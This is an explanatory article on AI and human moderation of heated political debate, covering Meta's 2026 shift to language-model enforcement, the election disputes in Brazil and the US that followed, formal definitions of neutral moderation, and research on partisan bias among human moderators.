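# AI moderators in heated political debates: neutrality, personal attacks and appeals

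## What does an AI moderator do in a political debate, and where is it in use?

An AI moderator is a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that applies a forum's rules to people's comments or steers their discussion, with or without human review. Content moderation means deciding what people may post on a website or app, and what happens to posts that break the rules. At first, volunteers and paid reviewers did most of it by hand, and software took over a growing share as posts became too numerous for them to review. More recently, some platforms have begun to give the work to language models. Political debate is among the hardest settings for an AI moderator because people disagree about values and often about the facts, and each side is quick to suspect that the moderator favours the other.

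In this invented exchange, three readers comment on a local newspaper's story about a plan to house asylum seekers in a disused hotel. Marta writes that crime doubled in the last town that tried this, and that anyone who backs the plan is stupid or being paid to back it. Owen replies that Marta is a racist who would let children sleep in the street, and links to police figures showing that crime in that town fell. Lena adds that somebody ought to let Marta find out what a night outdoors feels like.

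Suppose the newspaper forbids personal attacks and threats. Marta has insulted a whole group without naming anyone, and the moderator must decide whether that counts. Owen has attacked one reader by name, which looks like the clearer breach, although Owen would reply that "racist" describes Marta's position. Owen's comment also contains the only evidence in the thread, so deleting it but not Marta's would keep the claim about crime and remove the answer to it. Lena may be threatening Marta or making a bitter point about homelessness. Marta's crime figure may be false, but a ban on personal attacks is a conduct rule, which governs how people treat each other. Only a content rule, which limits what people may claim or advocate in any tone, would cover the figure.

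A ruling is a decision on whether a comment breaks a rule, along with any penalty. An AI moderator can also facilitate, which means steering the thread without judging anyone's comment, for instance by asking Marta which town she means or summarising where the two sides differ. Fact-checking means finding out whether crime in the other town rose or fell and telling readers, as users of X ask its chatbot Grok to do under disputed posts. One system can do all three, but mistakes in each do different kinds of harm. A bad ruling silences someone, while a bad fact-check puts the forum's authority behind a falsehood. Clumsy facilitation mostly annoys people, though a summary that omits one side's best point does that side some harm.

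### Classifiers and language models

The simplest automated tools are keyword filters, such as AutoModerator on Reddit and AutoMod on Discord, which act on any message that matches a pattern a moderator has written. To build a toxicity classifier, developers pay people to mark a large number of comments as toxic or not, then train a statistical model to predict those marks from the words. The classifier gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of raters expected to call it toxic. Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2017, works this way. The New York Times used Jigsaw's technology to sort reader comments so that its moderators could open more articles to discussion.

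The forum then picks thresholds. It might remove comments that score above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a person, and publish the rest. Lowering the upper threshold catches more abuse but also removes more comments that broke no rule. Changing the thresholds doesn't fix what the score fails to measure. The words "stupid" and "racist" would raise Marta's and Owen's scores, while Lena's remark contains no rude word and could easily pass. The score also isn't based on the forum's own rules, so a newspaper that allows insults against politicians but forbids them against fellow readers would need new labels and a newly trained classifier.

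A platform that uses a language model writes its rules and instructions in ordinary language in a policy prompt, and can change a rule by editing the prompt. It sends the model this prompt together with the comment and the thread above it. The model returns a ruling with reasons. For example, it might rule that Owen's first sentence breaks the ban on personal attacks, that the link to police figures does not, and that hiding the sentence is enough. Other software then carries out the ruling.

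Having the thread helps, because Lena's "night outdoors" makes sense only next to Owen's line about children in the street. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* draws the same contrast between older classifiers, which struggle with satire and changing slang, and language models, which should grasp more nuance in more languages. It is unclear how much more they grasp. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) still lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among their known weaknesses, along with bias and invented output. (The Board is an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.) The reasons a model gives for a ruling can help an author see what to change, but the model generates them in the same way it generates the ruling, and they may not describe what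 decided it. The model can also give a fluent explanation for a ruling that treats one political side more harshly than the other.

### From a nudge to a suspension

A moderator's mildest option is to do nothing. Next comes a nudge, a private prompt to reconsider, often shown before the comment appears. Marta might see a note that "stupid or on the payroll" could break the rules, with one button to edit and another to post anyway. A label leaves the comment up and adds a public notice, such as a warning about insults. Hiding part of a comment covers only the offending words, so readers would still see Owen's police figures. Removal takes down the whole comment. Suspension stops the author from posting on any subject, for an hour or permanently.

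Reduced reach is hard to place on this scale. The platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, often without telling the author. Someone who never learns of a penalty cannot contest it, and outsiders have trouble establishing whether it happened, even though reduced reach looks gentler than removal. Timing also makes penalties hard to rank. A comment restored the next morning returns after everyone has left the thread, and an hour's suspension on the day of a rally may hurt a campaign more than permanently losing an old post.

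### Meta's change of 2026

The largest deployment is at Meta. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company had long used AI to detect spam and abuse while paying contractors such as Accenture for human reviewers. In 2025, Meta wrote that it was beginning to see language models "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

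In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only once it has consistently done better than existing methods.

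By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The Decoder, also citing the Financial Times, says the models reached the halfway mark in 2025. Meta told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

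These averages can improve while moderation of political speech gets worse. Suppose human reviewers make 100,000 decisions, 2,000 of them about political posts, and get 5% wrong in both political and other cases. They make 5,000 mistakes, including 100 on political posts. A model with 13% fewer mistakes makes 4,350. If 300 of those are on political posts, the political error rate has tripled, from 5% to 15%, but the company's claim is still true. All 300 mistakes could affect one party without changing the average. The average also gives wrongly removing a campaign's page in the last week before a vote the same weight as wrongly blocking a shoe advertisement.

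Meta's published results by topic do not fill the gap. They cover attempts to steal passwords, where the new system stopped 5,000 a day that no review team had caught; sexual solicitation, where it found twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes; and impersonation of celebrities. These cases usually have a factual answer. Careful reviewers disagree about whether "racist" is an insult or a criticism, so someone has to decide the correct ruling before anyone can count mistakes. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. If those reviewers leaned one way on political insults, a model that copied them perfectly would lean the same way, and testing it against their decisions would show no errors.

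### Three election disputes

In October 2026 a sitting president, a protest movement and a candidate for the US Senate accused Meta of election interference. Where Meta gave details, it cited fraud checks, security software, technical faults and an image generator. It has not traced any of the disputes to a language model misreading a comment. The cases are still relevant because they show automated enforcement failing at the worst time for the people affected, who then found it hard to get an explanation.

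Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the incumbent, faced Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, in Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October. On 10 October Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court. *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta* (Savarese, 2026) reports that the allegations in the filing included "unjustified reductions in reach" for Lula's posts and artificially inflated visibility for Bolsonaro's. The campaign also said that Meta's AI tool in WhatsApp refused to make campaign images of Lula but made them for his opponent. Wallace reports another claim from the campaign's filings, that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president.

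On 15 October Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta to apply identical criteria to both candidates in its AI tool, and not to reduce distribution, restrict searches or remove posts in ways that created an imbalance between them. Disobeying carried a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. A majority of the court backed the order the next day (Morales, 2026, *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta*). On 19 October the court found Meta's response insufficient, doubled the daily fine and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, *Brazilian court orders Meta to prove Lula and Bolsonaro get equal treatment*).

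*Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (Savarese, 2026) reports that Meta denied any political bias but admitted several faults. One froze view counts on Instagram's short videos in more than 100 countries, though Meta said it did not affect distribution. Another disrupted the creation of advertisements from existing posts for a day. A loophole in the image tool involving first names and electoral numbers let people keep making images of Bolsonaro for a day after some users could no longer make them of Lula. Meta did not explain why Bolsonaro's channels had received algorithmic recommendations, which the court had ruled illegal. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

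Meta then listed 17 measures for the court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Brazil's electoral prosecutors were not satisfied, arguing that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined the technical explanation. The argument has some force, but a technical fault can affect candidates unequally by accident, as when a loophole depends on a candidate's name. Bolsonaro's campaign joined the case, complaining that it too had been treated unfairly.

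Lula won with 51.8% of valid votes. On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais for missing deadlines and providing incomplete and opaque information, according to Maia (2026) in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*. Emerenciano (2026) reports in *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais* that the vote was unanimous. The reporting judge had proposed a penalty equivalent to nine days and rejected a finding of contempt, according to Macia (2026) in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*. The grounds for the fine concern Meta's failure to account for itself and do not prove that it had favoured Bolsonaro.

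The second dispute began on 17 October, when the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held a national day of action to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, its Instagram account went offline for about 90 minutes, and organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, quotes two explanations from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone. Stone first said that posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency had triggered automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Stone then said that security systems had detected a tool from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the usual volume.

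Meta admitted that it had wrongly suspended the No Kings Instagram account and apologised. According to Meta's second explanation, a security system had mistaken fast reading for bot activity, and no person or system had judged what No Kings said. Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) adds that an automated review took about an hour to find the mistake. The coalition also alleged that Meta's platforms had suppressed other posts about No Kings and early voting, which Meta's apology did not cover. The Oversight Board (2026) asked in a statement of 20 October why the account was outside cross-check, a Meta programme that can guarantee important civic groups a human review before enforcement. The Board also criticised the over-enforcement of fraud rules against Lula's advertising accounts, which it thought expert reviewers should have handled.

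Ten days after the No Kings suspension, Instagram took down "Latinos Con Angie", a page run by the campaign of Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida. Nixon's staff were posting from a rally at the time, a week before the election. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes Instagram's notice, which cited rules on "account integrity" and gave Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal, almost six months after polling day. Nixon said the page was back about an hour later (Ferguson, 2026, *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate’s Instagram Page?*). Wallace reports that Meta later blamed an automated error. Activists took the repeated suspensions as a sign of intent but have not produced direct evidence of it.

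All three complaints came from opponents of the political right, but three prominent cases cannot establish a pattern. Nobody outside Meta knows how many campaign accounts its systems restricted that autumn, on which side, or how many of those restrictions were correct. The Board also complained that Meta publishes counts of advertisements stored and accounts removed, but no measure of how well its election enforcement works.

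Looser enforcement would not solve the problem either, because moderation systems can also miss content they should block. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes a test of this. Before the first round of the election, Amnesty submitted 15 advertisements to Facebook, 14 of them containing election disinformation, and reported that Meta's checks had failed to catch such material. Lower thresholds for enforcement would stop more of those advertisements but, other things equal, would also suspend more legitimate accounts.

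### Warnings from inside, and an inquiry

On 25 November the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who blamed the move to AI for moderation errors with political consequences. They described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and AI systems that missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee who said that even people with contacts inside Meta now find it very difficult to reach someone who can help with a complicated case. Some staff also suggested that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious decisions, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24, 2026). The same article reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's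 platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of the rise could come from more people knowing where to report a takedown.

Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and called claims that enforcement depends on political affiliation "baseless". It repeated the 13% and 10% figures, this time adding "on average", and said that people can appeal. This does not fully answer the employees, who were describing failures in nuanced cases and in languages other than English, which an average over all cases can hide.

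The Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of language models in content moderation on 1 October, before any of the election disputes and more than six months after Meta announced that the models would replace classifiers and human reviewers. The Board sees several benefits in the models: fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, enforcement at a scale that classifiers and people cannot reach, and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to publish guidance for the industry. Its first question to the public is how language models compare, at scale, with the classifiers and human reviewers they are replacing. It also asks how platforms should test and audit the models, when a case should go to a person, and what users should be told about the ruling and how to appeal it.

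## What would it mean to moderate without taking a side, and do human moderators manage it?

People who ask for a neutral moderator may want any of four things, which often conflict in practice. Meta answered its critics by saying that the same rules apply to everyone, while Brazil's electoral court also wanted no imbalance between the candidates. A moderator who applies the same rules to everyone can still create an imbalance if one campaign breaks them more often than the other. Others want a moderator that polices manners and ignores opinions, or one whose decisions both camps would call fair.

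### Judging conduct and ignoring content

Wikipedia has policed conduct in this way for more than twenty years. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales set up the Arbitration Committee in December 2003 as the final panel for disputes among editors of the English edition. The committee can ban an editor from a topic or from the site, but it tries not to decide what an article should say. In *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder*, Hoffman and Mehra (2009) analyzed its cases statistically and found that it mostly kept to this principle and that particular kinds of misconduct tended to bring particular penalties. They concluded that the system does more to weed out problem users and bring potentially productive ones back than to make peace between opponents.

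Judging only conduct lets the arbitrators rule on a quarrel about Gaza without agreeing on anything about Gaza. In January 2025 the committee barred eight editors from articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict because of how they had behaved. Press reports described six of them as pro-Palestine and two as pro-Israel. That split alone doesn't show whether the committee was fair, and an even split wouldn't either, because fairness depends on how many editors on each side had misbehaved.

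A case about Poland exposed the weakness of the approach. In 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein accused a group of editors of distorting Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust there, and the committee opened an investigation. According to the Jewish news agency JTA, the committee took no position on the historical dispute but found that editors had broken the code of conduct. Klein replied that the committee had told editors there was "no problem with falsifying the past" as long as they were civil. Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth* quotes Klein's similar complaint that the draft ruling passed over "egregiously false content" to deal with things like uncivil language.

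The committee did address the problem in part. It confirmed that manipulating sources is misconduct, tightened the restrictions on which sources editors could use, and barred three editors from the topic. But to find that an editor misrepresented a book, an arbitrator has to compare the book with what the editor wrote, which is partly a judgement about content. The committee therefore had to shift its line between conduct and content to decide the case.

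In the newspaper thread about the asylum hotel, a moderator enforcing a conduct rule would leave Marta's crime figure up even if it were false. The rule also favours people who can word a harsh proposal politely. If someone argued politely that the families in the hotel should sleep outdoors, and a member of one of those families replied with an obscenity, a moderator applying a strict conduct rule would remove only the reply.

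### Equal treatment and equal results

Applying a rule equally seems like the least a moderator owes people, but a moderator can also enforce a lopsided rule consistently. If Owen's "racist" breaks the rule, so does the same word from Marta. Yet a forum that forbids "racist" but allows "traitor" puts a heavier burden on whichever side is more likely to use "racist", however evenly it treats individual comments. Equal enforcement will not reassure people who disagree about the rule itself.

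Equal results are easier to check, because an outsider can count how many comments each side posted and how many were removed, without having to interpret them. But if the sides break the rule at different rates, the moderator can equalise the results only by sparing offenders on one side or punishing innocent people on the other. If equal removals were guaranteed, extra abuse from one side would also lead to extra removals on both.

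Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, state both ideas as conditional probabilities, using terms from research on fairness in algorithms. Equal results correspond to independence:

Pr(removed | left) = Pr(removed | right)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the probability of removal given that a comment comes from the left. Equal treatment corresponds to separation:

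Pr(removed | left, J) = Pr(removed | right, J), for every value of J

Here J stands for everything that may legitimately influence a ruling, such as whether a comment contains hate speech. In the simplest case, J is just whether the comment breaks the rule. Separation then requires the moderator to catch the same share of each side's violations and to wrongly remove the same share of each side's comments that broke no rule.

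Suppose two sides post 1,000 comments each. Side A breaks the rule in 100 of them and side B in 50. The moderator catches 80% of each side's violations and wrongly removes 2% of each side's other comments. In the last column, B's wrongful removal rate doubles to 4% and nothing else changes.

| | Side A | Side B, treated the same | Side B, wrongful removals doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the rule | 100 | 50 | 50 |
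| Comments that do not | 900 | 950 | 950 |
| Violations removed | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongful removals | 18 | 19 | 38 |
| All removals | 98 | 59 | 78 |

In the first two columns, separation holds but independence fails, because the moderator removes 9.8% of A's comments and only 5.9% of B's. In the last column the totals are closer, at 98 and 78, so the moderator looks more balanced to anyone who counts removals. But an innocent comment from side B is now twice as likely to be removed as one from side A. To make the totals equal this way, the moderator would have to remove 58 of B's 950 innocent comments, about three times A's rate. Alternatively, it could equalize the totals by catching only 41 of A's 100 violations.

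The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If b is the share of a side's comments that break the rule, c is the share of violations the moderator catches, and w is the share of rule-abiding comments it wrongly removes, then that side loses a share of its comments equal to bc + (1 − b)w. If c and w are the same for both sides, the gap between their removal rates is (b for A − b for B) × (c − w). In the example that is 0.05 × 0.78, or 3.9 percentage points. The gap disappears only if both sides break the rule equally often, or if c equals w, meaning the moderator is as likely to remove a comment that follows the rule as one that breaks it.

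Side B has a grievance even when the moderator treats every comment alike. Of B's 59 removed comments, 19 (32%) broke no rule, compared with 18 of A's 98 (18%). B has fewer violations for the moderator to find, so mistakes make up a larger share of its removals. Both sides can therefore complain truthfully about an even-handed moderator, A because it lost far more comments and B because its removals were more often wrong.

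### Which side breaks the rules more often?

The example assumes 100 violations on one side and 50 on the other. On a real forum, someone has to produce those counts by deciding which comments broke the rule, and the two sides disagree about that. Researchers working with hundreds of thousands of posts usually leave the decision to an automated classifier, which also makes mistakes.

Those mistakes can hide a bias. Suppose both sides break the rule in 50 of every 1,000 comments, but a classifier also flags 50 harmless comments per 1,000 from side A because they contain a word common on that side. A moderator that misreads the word the same way will remove too many of A's comments. An auditor who uses the classifier to measure rule-breaking will conclude that A broke the rule twice as often, adjust for that, and find no bias.

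Two studies from 2026 drew on the same collection of X posts about the November 2024 US presidential election. One of them, *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to label 726,566 original posts from the five weeks around the vote as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and OpenAI's moderation model to flag harmful content. The moderation model flagged 21.4% of right-leaning posts, 18.9% of left-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral ones.

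The gap was 2.5 points overall but varied widely by subject. On immigration the model flagged 36.8% of right-leaning posts and 18.5% of left-leaning ones, and on abortion 34.0% and 17.5%. On the economy it flagged 8.8% of right-leaning posts and 9.4% of left-leaning ones. The balance of removals could therefore differ between a forum where people mainly argue about taxes and one where they argue about borders, even with the same members and the same rule.

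Right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones in the collection by almost three to one. A moderator that removed everything the model flagged would have taken down roughly 77,000 posts from the right and 23,000 from the left. Someone who saw only those totals might suspect gross bias, although the model flagged posts from the two sides at fairly similar rates.

Cao and colleagues treat the model's output as a proxy for toxicity and warn that it may not reliably distinguish a description of violence from hostility towards a person. This could matter a great deal for violent crime, where the model flagged 57.8% of all posts, many of which may have been describing crimes. If one side talks about crime in more graphic detail, it will look more toxic without insulting anyone. X may also have removed some of the worst posts before anyone collected them, in which case the remaining posts understate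 the abuse on whichever side X moderated more.

In *F*** You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used a different classifier and a different selection of posts, and found almost no gap. They scored 261,501 original posts and 2.4 million direct replies with Jigsaw's Perspective. Republican posts were more toxic than Democratic ones, and the difference was highly statistically significant, as even a tiny difference can be in a data set this large. But the effect was negligible. Cliff's delta was 0.014, which means that a randomly chosen Republican post has a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 50.7% of the time.

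People in both parties were more toxic when replying to the other party than to their own. The median toxicity score was 0.263 for Democratic replies to Republican posts and 0.237 for Republican replies to Democratic posts. But Republican accounts sent 756,671 replies across party lines and Democratic accounts only 205,607, so Democratic posts attracted more toxic replies overall. Which side looks worse depends on whether one counts original posts, the typical hostile reply or the total hostility received. Singh and colleagues also cite an analysis of nine countries that found no consistent difference between left and right in how much toxicity each produced.

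Data on what people share can show the opposite pattern. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) followed more than 13 million Twitter users as they shared messages from members of the US Congress between 2009 and 2019. The messages that liberals shared scored as relatively more toxic on a standard classifier. A newspaper in another country could not use any of these figures to work out how often Marta's side and Owen's side break its own ban on personal attacks. It would need people from both sides to read a sample of its comments and apply that rule.

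### Neutral rules with unequal penalties

A gap in penalties can be large enough to need explaining even when the base rates are disputed. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes such a gap, which Mosleh and four co-authors analysed in the journal Nature. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

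The researchers had also recorded which news sites these people linked to in the month before the election. Professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, and because critics accuse fact-checkers of leaning left, politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated them too. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Similar differences appeared in seven other data sets covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

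A politically neutral policy against misinformation could therefore have produced unequal suspensions. Mosleh and colleagues say this does not prove Twitter was neutral. They argue that the suspension figures alone cannot settle the question, and they would say the same if the left had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often. Testing for separation would require comparing users who had behaved alike, and sharing links to unreliable sites is only a rough proxy for breaking a platform's rules.

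Balanced ratings also don't settle which rule a platform should enforce. A ban on misinformation is a content rule. Someone who thinks a platform should not penalise people for sharing bad journalism will object to the suspensions even if Twitter applied the policy perfectly, because they object to the policy itself.

Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, reviewed eight years of research for the advocacy group Public Knowledge and similarly concluded that unequal moderation of conservatives reflects unequal behaviour. The review found stronger evidence of unfairness towards other groups, including people of colour, religious minorities and LGBTQ+ people. Automated systems can miss the context of their posts and remove ones that broke no rule. A moderator can therefore pass a test comparing left with right and still treat some people on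 each side badly.

### Decisions that both sides approve of

Another way to define neutrality is to ask the people involved. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval for chatbots that answer controversial questions. The chatbot should give the answer that the highest percentage of people on each side say fairly includes their perspective, as long as that percentage is the same for each side. They do not have to prefer the answer or agree with it. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia's policy on article text, under which all the main participants in a dispute should be able to accept that an article presents their views accurately.

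Suppose 80% of the left and 20% of the right approve of one answer, 45% of each side approve of a second, and 15% of each side approve of a third. The first fails because the two sides approve of it at different rates. The second and third both pass, and the second wins because more people approve of it. In principle, a developer could survey people about many possible answers, train a model to predict the results, and use the predictions to steer the chatbot.

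Stray wrote the definition for answers, and it is hard to apply to rulings. An answer about the asylum hotel can include both Marta's and Owen's arguments, but a ruling on whether "racist" breaks the rule has to be yes or no, and one of them will probably dislike the result. The forum would need a different test, perhaps whether each side thinks the moderator applied the rule fairly across a month of cases.

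Partisans may disapprove whatever the moderator does. Stray points to the hostile media effect, the well-replicated finding that people on both sides of a bitter dispute see even careful, balanced coverage as biased against them. He suggests that on a question such as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best available answer might win only 20% approval from each side. Taken literally, the condition of equal approval can also make both sides worse off, because it would reject a policy that 60% of one side and 25% of the other call fair in favour of one that 20% of each side call fair. Choosing the policy with the highest approval from whichever side likes it less would avoid that result, but a side could still gain influence by refusing to approve of anything.

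Someone also has to decide who the sides are. A debate about housing asylum seekers might divide people by party, by neighbourhood or by whether they work in the hotel trade. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, and admits that an attacker could try to make a fringe position look widely held. The case for the standard rests on respect for people who hold opposing views, and does not depend on their views being equally good. Stray offers it as a default for when nobody knows better what a fair answer would be.

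Approval across political lines does not guarantee equal results either. Community Notes, the system on X in which users flag misleading posts and add context, relies on a form of bridging, which gives weight to approval from people who usually disagree. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that this system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and found no meaningful surplus of Republicans on X that could explain the difference.

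### How human moderators have done

Any study of bias has to compare a moderator's decisions with what the comments deserved, and studies of human moderators do this in very different ways. In an experiment, the researchers can write the comments themselves. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes three studies in which the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked online workers to help clean up a new political blog, which was fictional. The workers were told that readers had complained about inappropriate comments, then chose which to delete with little further guidance. Some comments supported the worker's position on an issue such as gun rights or abortion and others opposed it, and the researchers made some offensive and others polite.

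The researchers also measured identity fusion, the degree to which someone feels at one with a political cause. Strongly fused people deleted almost 30% of the comments that opposed their views and about 16% of those that agreed with them. Weakly fused people deleted about 20% of both. Strongly fused people were quicker to delete opposing comments even when those comments were polite. Separation, as defined above, fails for these people because they treat comments that are equal under the rules differently.

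The participants were paid volunteers with no community to look after and almost no rules to follow, so the percentages may not apply to experienced moderators. The researchers also couldn't assign people to be fused with a cause, and those who are may differ from others in other ways. The experiment is better evidence that committed partisans can moderate unfairly when they have few constraints than of how often real moderators do.

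Volunteers run Reddit's communities and have wide discretion over what to remove. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) used a data set of removed comments from 1.2 million users to estimate the political leanings of moderators and commenters. It found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own politics. Users who had a comment removed then wrote less about politics in that community than similar users who had not. In a simulation, the biased removals made the communities more one-sided.

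Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that the bias was not limited to either side. The study covered more than a hundred local communities, where users and moderators both leaned left on average. Dataconomy (2024) reports average scores of 58 for users and 62 for moderators, on a scale where 0 is a staunch Republican and 100 a staunch Democrat. That four-point gap is modest, and a conservative commenter is affected less by it than by the number of communities where the moderators are on the other side. The analysis drew on more than 600 million comments, and as with the toxicity scores from X, a statistically significant bias at that scale may still be small.

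Big Issues Debate, a debating group on the knitting and crochet site Ravelry, had set procedures where Reddit relies on discretion. *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, by Shen, Yoder and colleagues, analyzes 350,376 posts by 3,320 of the group's users over almost ten years. The group's rules banned personal attacks and required civility. Users flagged posts, and moderators decided whether a flagged post broke a rule, usually striking out the offending words if it did. Moderators could not moderate a thread they had argued in. Conservatives, who were in the minority, often complained that the moderators were against them.

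Shen and colleagues used the group's "agree" and "disagree" buttons to identify people who usually held minority views. They then used a statistical model of each post's language to find the kinds of remark that most often led to moderation, such as dismissive exclamations and harsh comments about another person. This let them compare posts by majority and minority users with similar levels of such remarks. The odds of moderation were 5.7 times as high for minority users. But the effect was small by another measure (Cohen's d of 0.13), and the researchers concluded that users were exaggerating a real but negligible bias.

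The two figures look contradictory because moderation was rare, affecting a few per cent of posts at most. If a majority user's post had a 0.5% chance of moderation, 5.7 times the odds would raise a minority user's chance to about 2.8%. That is about two extra posts in every hundred, so most of what conservatives wrote was not moderated, but it is also more than five times the risk. "Negligible" seems a harsh verdict on complaints from people who faced that difference. The researchers also inferred the exaggeration from users' forum posts, without asking them to estimate the bias.

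Most people who complained after losing part of a post accepted that they had broken a rule, but objected that others had done the same and had not been punished. In terms of separation, they were alleging unequal catch rates, which could arise without any prejudice among the moderators. Suppose the moderators correctly strike out every flagged violation, but the majority flags 90% of the minority's violations while the minority, having fewer people, flags only 50% of the majority's. The catch rates are then 90% for the minority and 50% for the majority. Shen and colleagues acknowledge uneven flagging as a possible explanation. Uneven flagging would affect any moderator, human or automated, that looks only at what users report.

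The moderators' political views might still have affected their decisions. Rules like "Behave civilly" are vague enough for people to excuse their friends, and for offenders to excuse themselves and blame the moderator. The researchers did not know which moderator had made each decision or what that person's politics were, so they could not separate the effects of prejudice from those of uneven flagging.

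Evidence from YouTube seems at first to contradict all of this. *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) compared snapshots of 84,068 comments under 258 political videos, taken in January and June 2018, and counted a comment as moderated if it had disappeared by the second snapshot. Under right-leaning videos, 4.20% of comments had disappeared, compared with 2.35% under left-leaning videos. Moderation therefore failed the test of independence from political leaning, and on their own these figures could be used to support claims of bias against conservatives.

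Comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swearing, however, and the videos had more dislikes and more often contained false claims. The researchers adjusted for such differences with propensity scores, which estimate from these characteristics how likely each comment was to appear under a right-leaning video. They then matched comments with similar scores from the two sides, so that both groups had much the same mix of swearing, dislikes and false claims. Among matched comments, the removal rates were 2.52% and 2.51%. The uncertainty around the gap ran from about 0.17 percentage points in one direction to 0.16 in the other, which rules out a large average difference of the kind the raw figures suggested.

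The result depends on what belongs in J, the list of things that may legitimately influence a ruling. Swearing clearly belongs there if the forum bans it. Dislikes are harder to classify, because political opponents may dislike a video and report the comments under it in the same visit. In that case, adjusting for dislikes counts their hostility as a legitimate reason for the extra removals. The results also became unstable when Jiang and colleagues left out channels near the political centre, with some cut-off points showing bias against the right and others against the left.

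More importantly, the study measured the video's politics, not the commenter's, and nobody outside YouTube could tell whether YouTube's staff or software, the uploader, or the commenter had removed a comment. Suppose that uploaders on both sides delete 6% of comments from opponents and 2% from supporters, and that a quarter of the comments under every video come from opponents. Left-leaning and right-leaning videos would then both lose 3% of their comments, so the study would find no difference between them even though every uploader was biased.

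This explains much of the apparent conflict with Reddit. Huang and colleagues asked whether moderators removed the comments of people who disagreed with them, while Jiang and colleagues asked whether one side's videos lost more comments than the other's. Both answers can be right, because moderators can be biased against their opponents without creating an overall bias against the left or the right, as long as enough moderators on each side do it. The Ravelry group had one team of moderators and one dominant side, so there was no second community with the opposite bias to cancel out its own.

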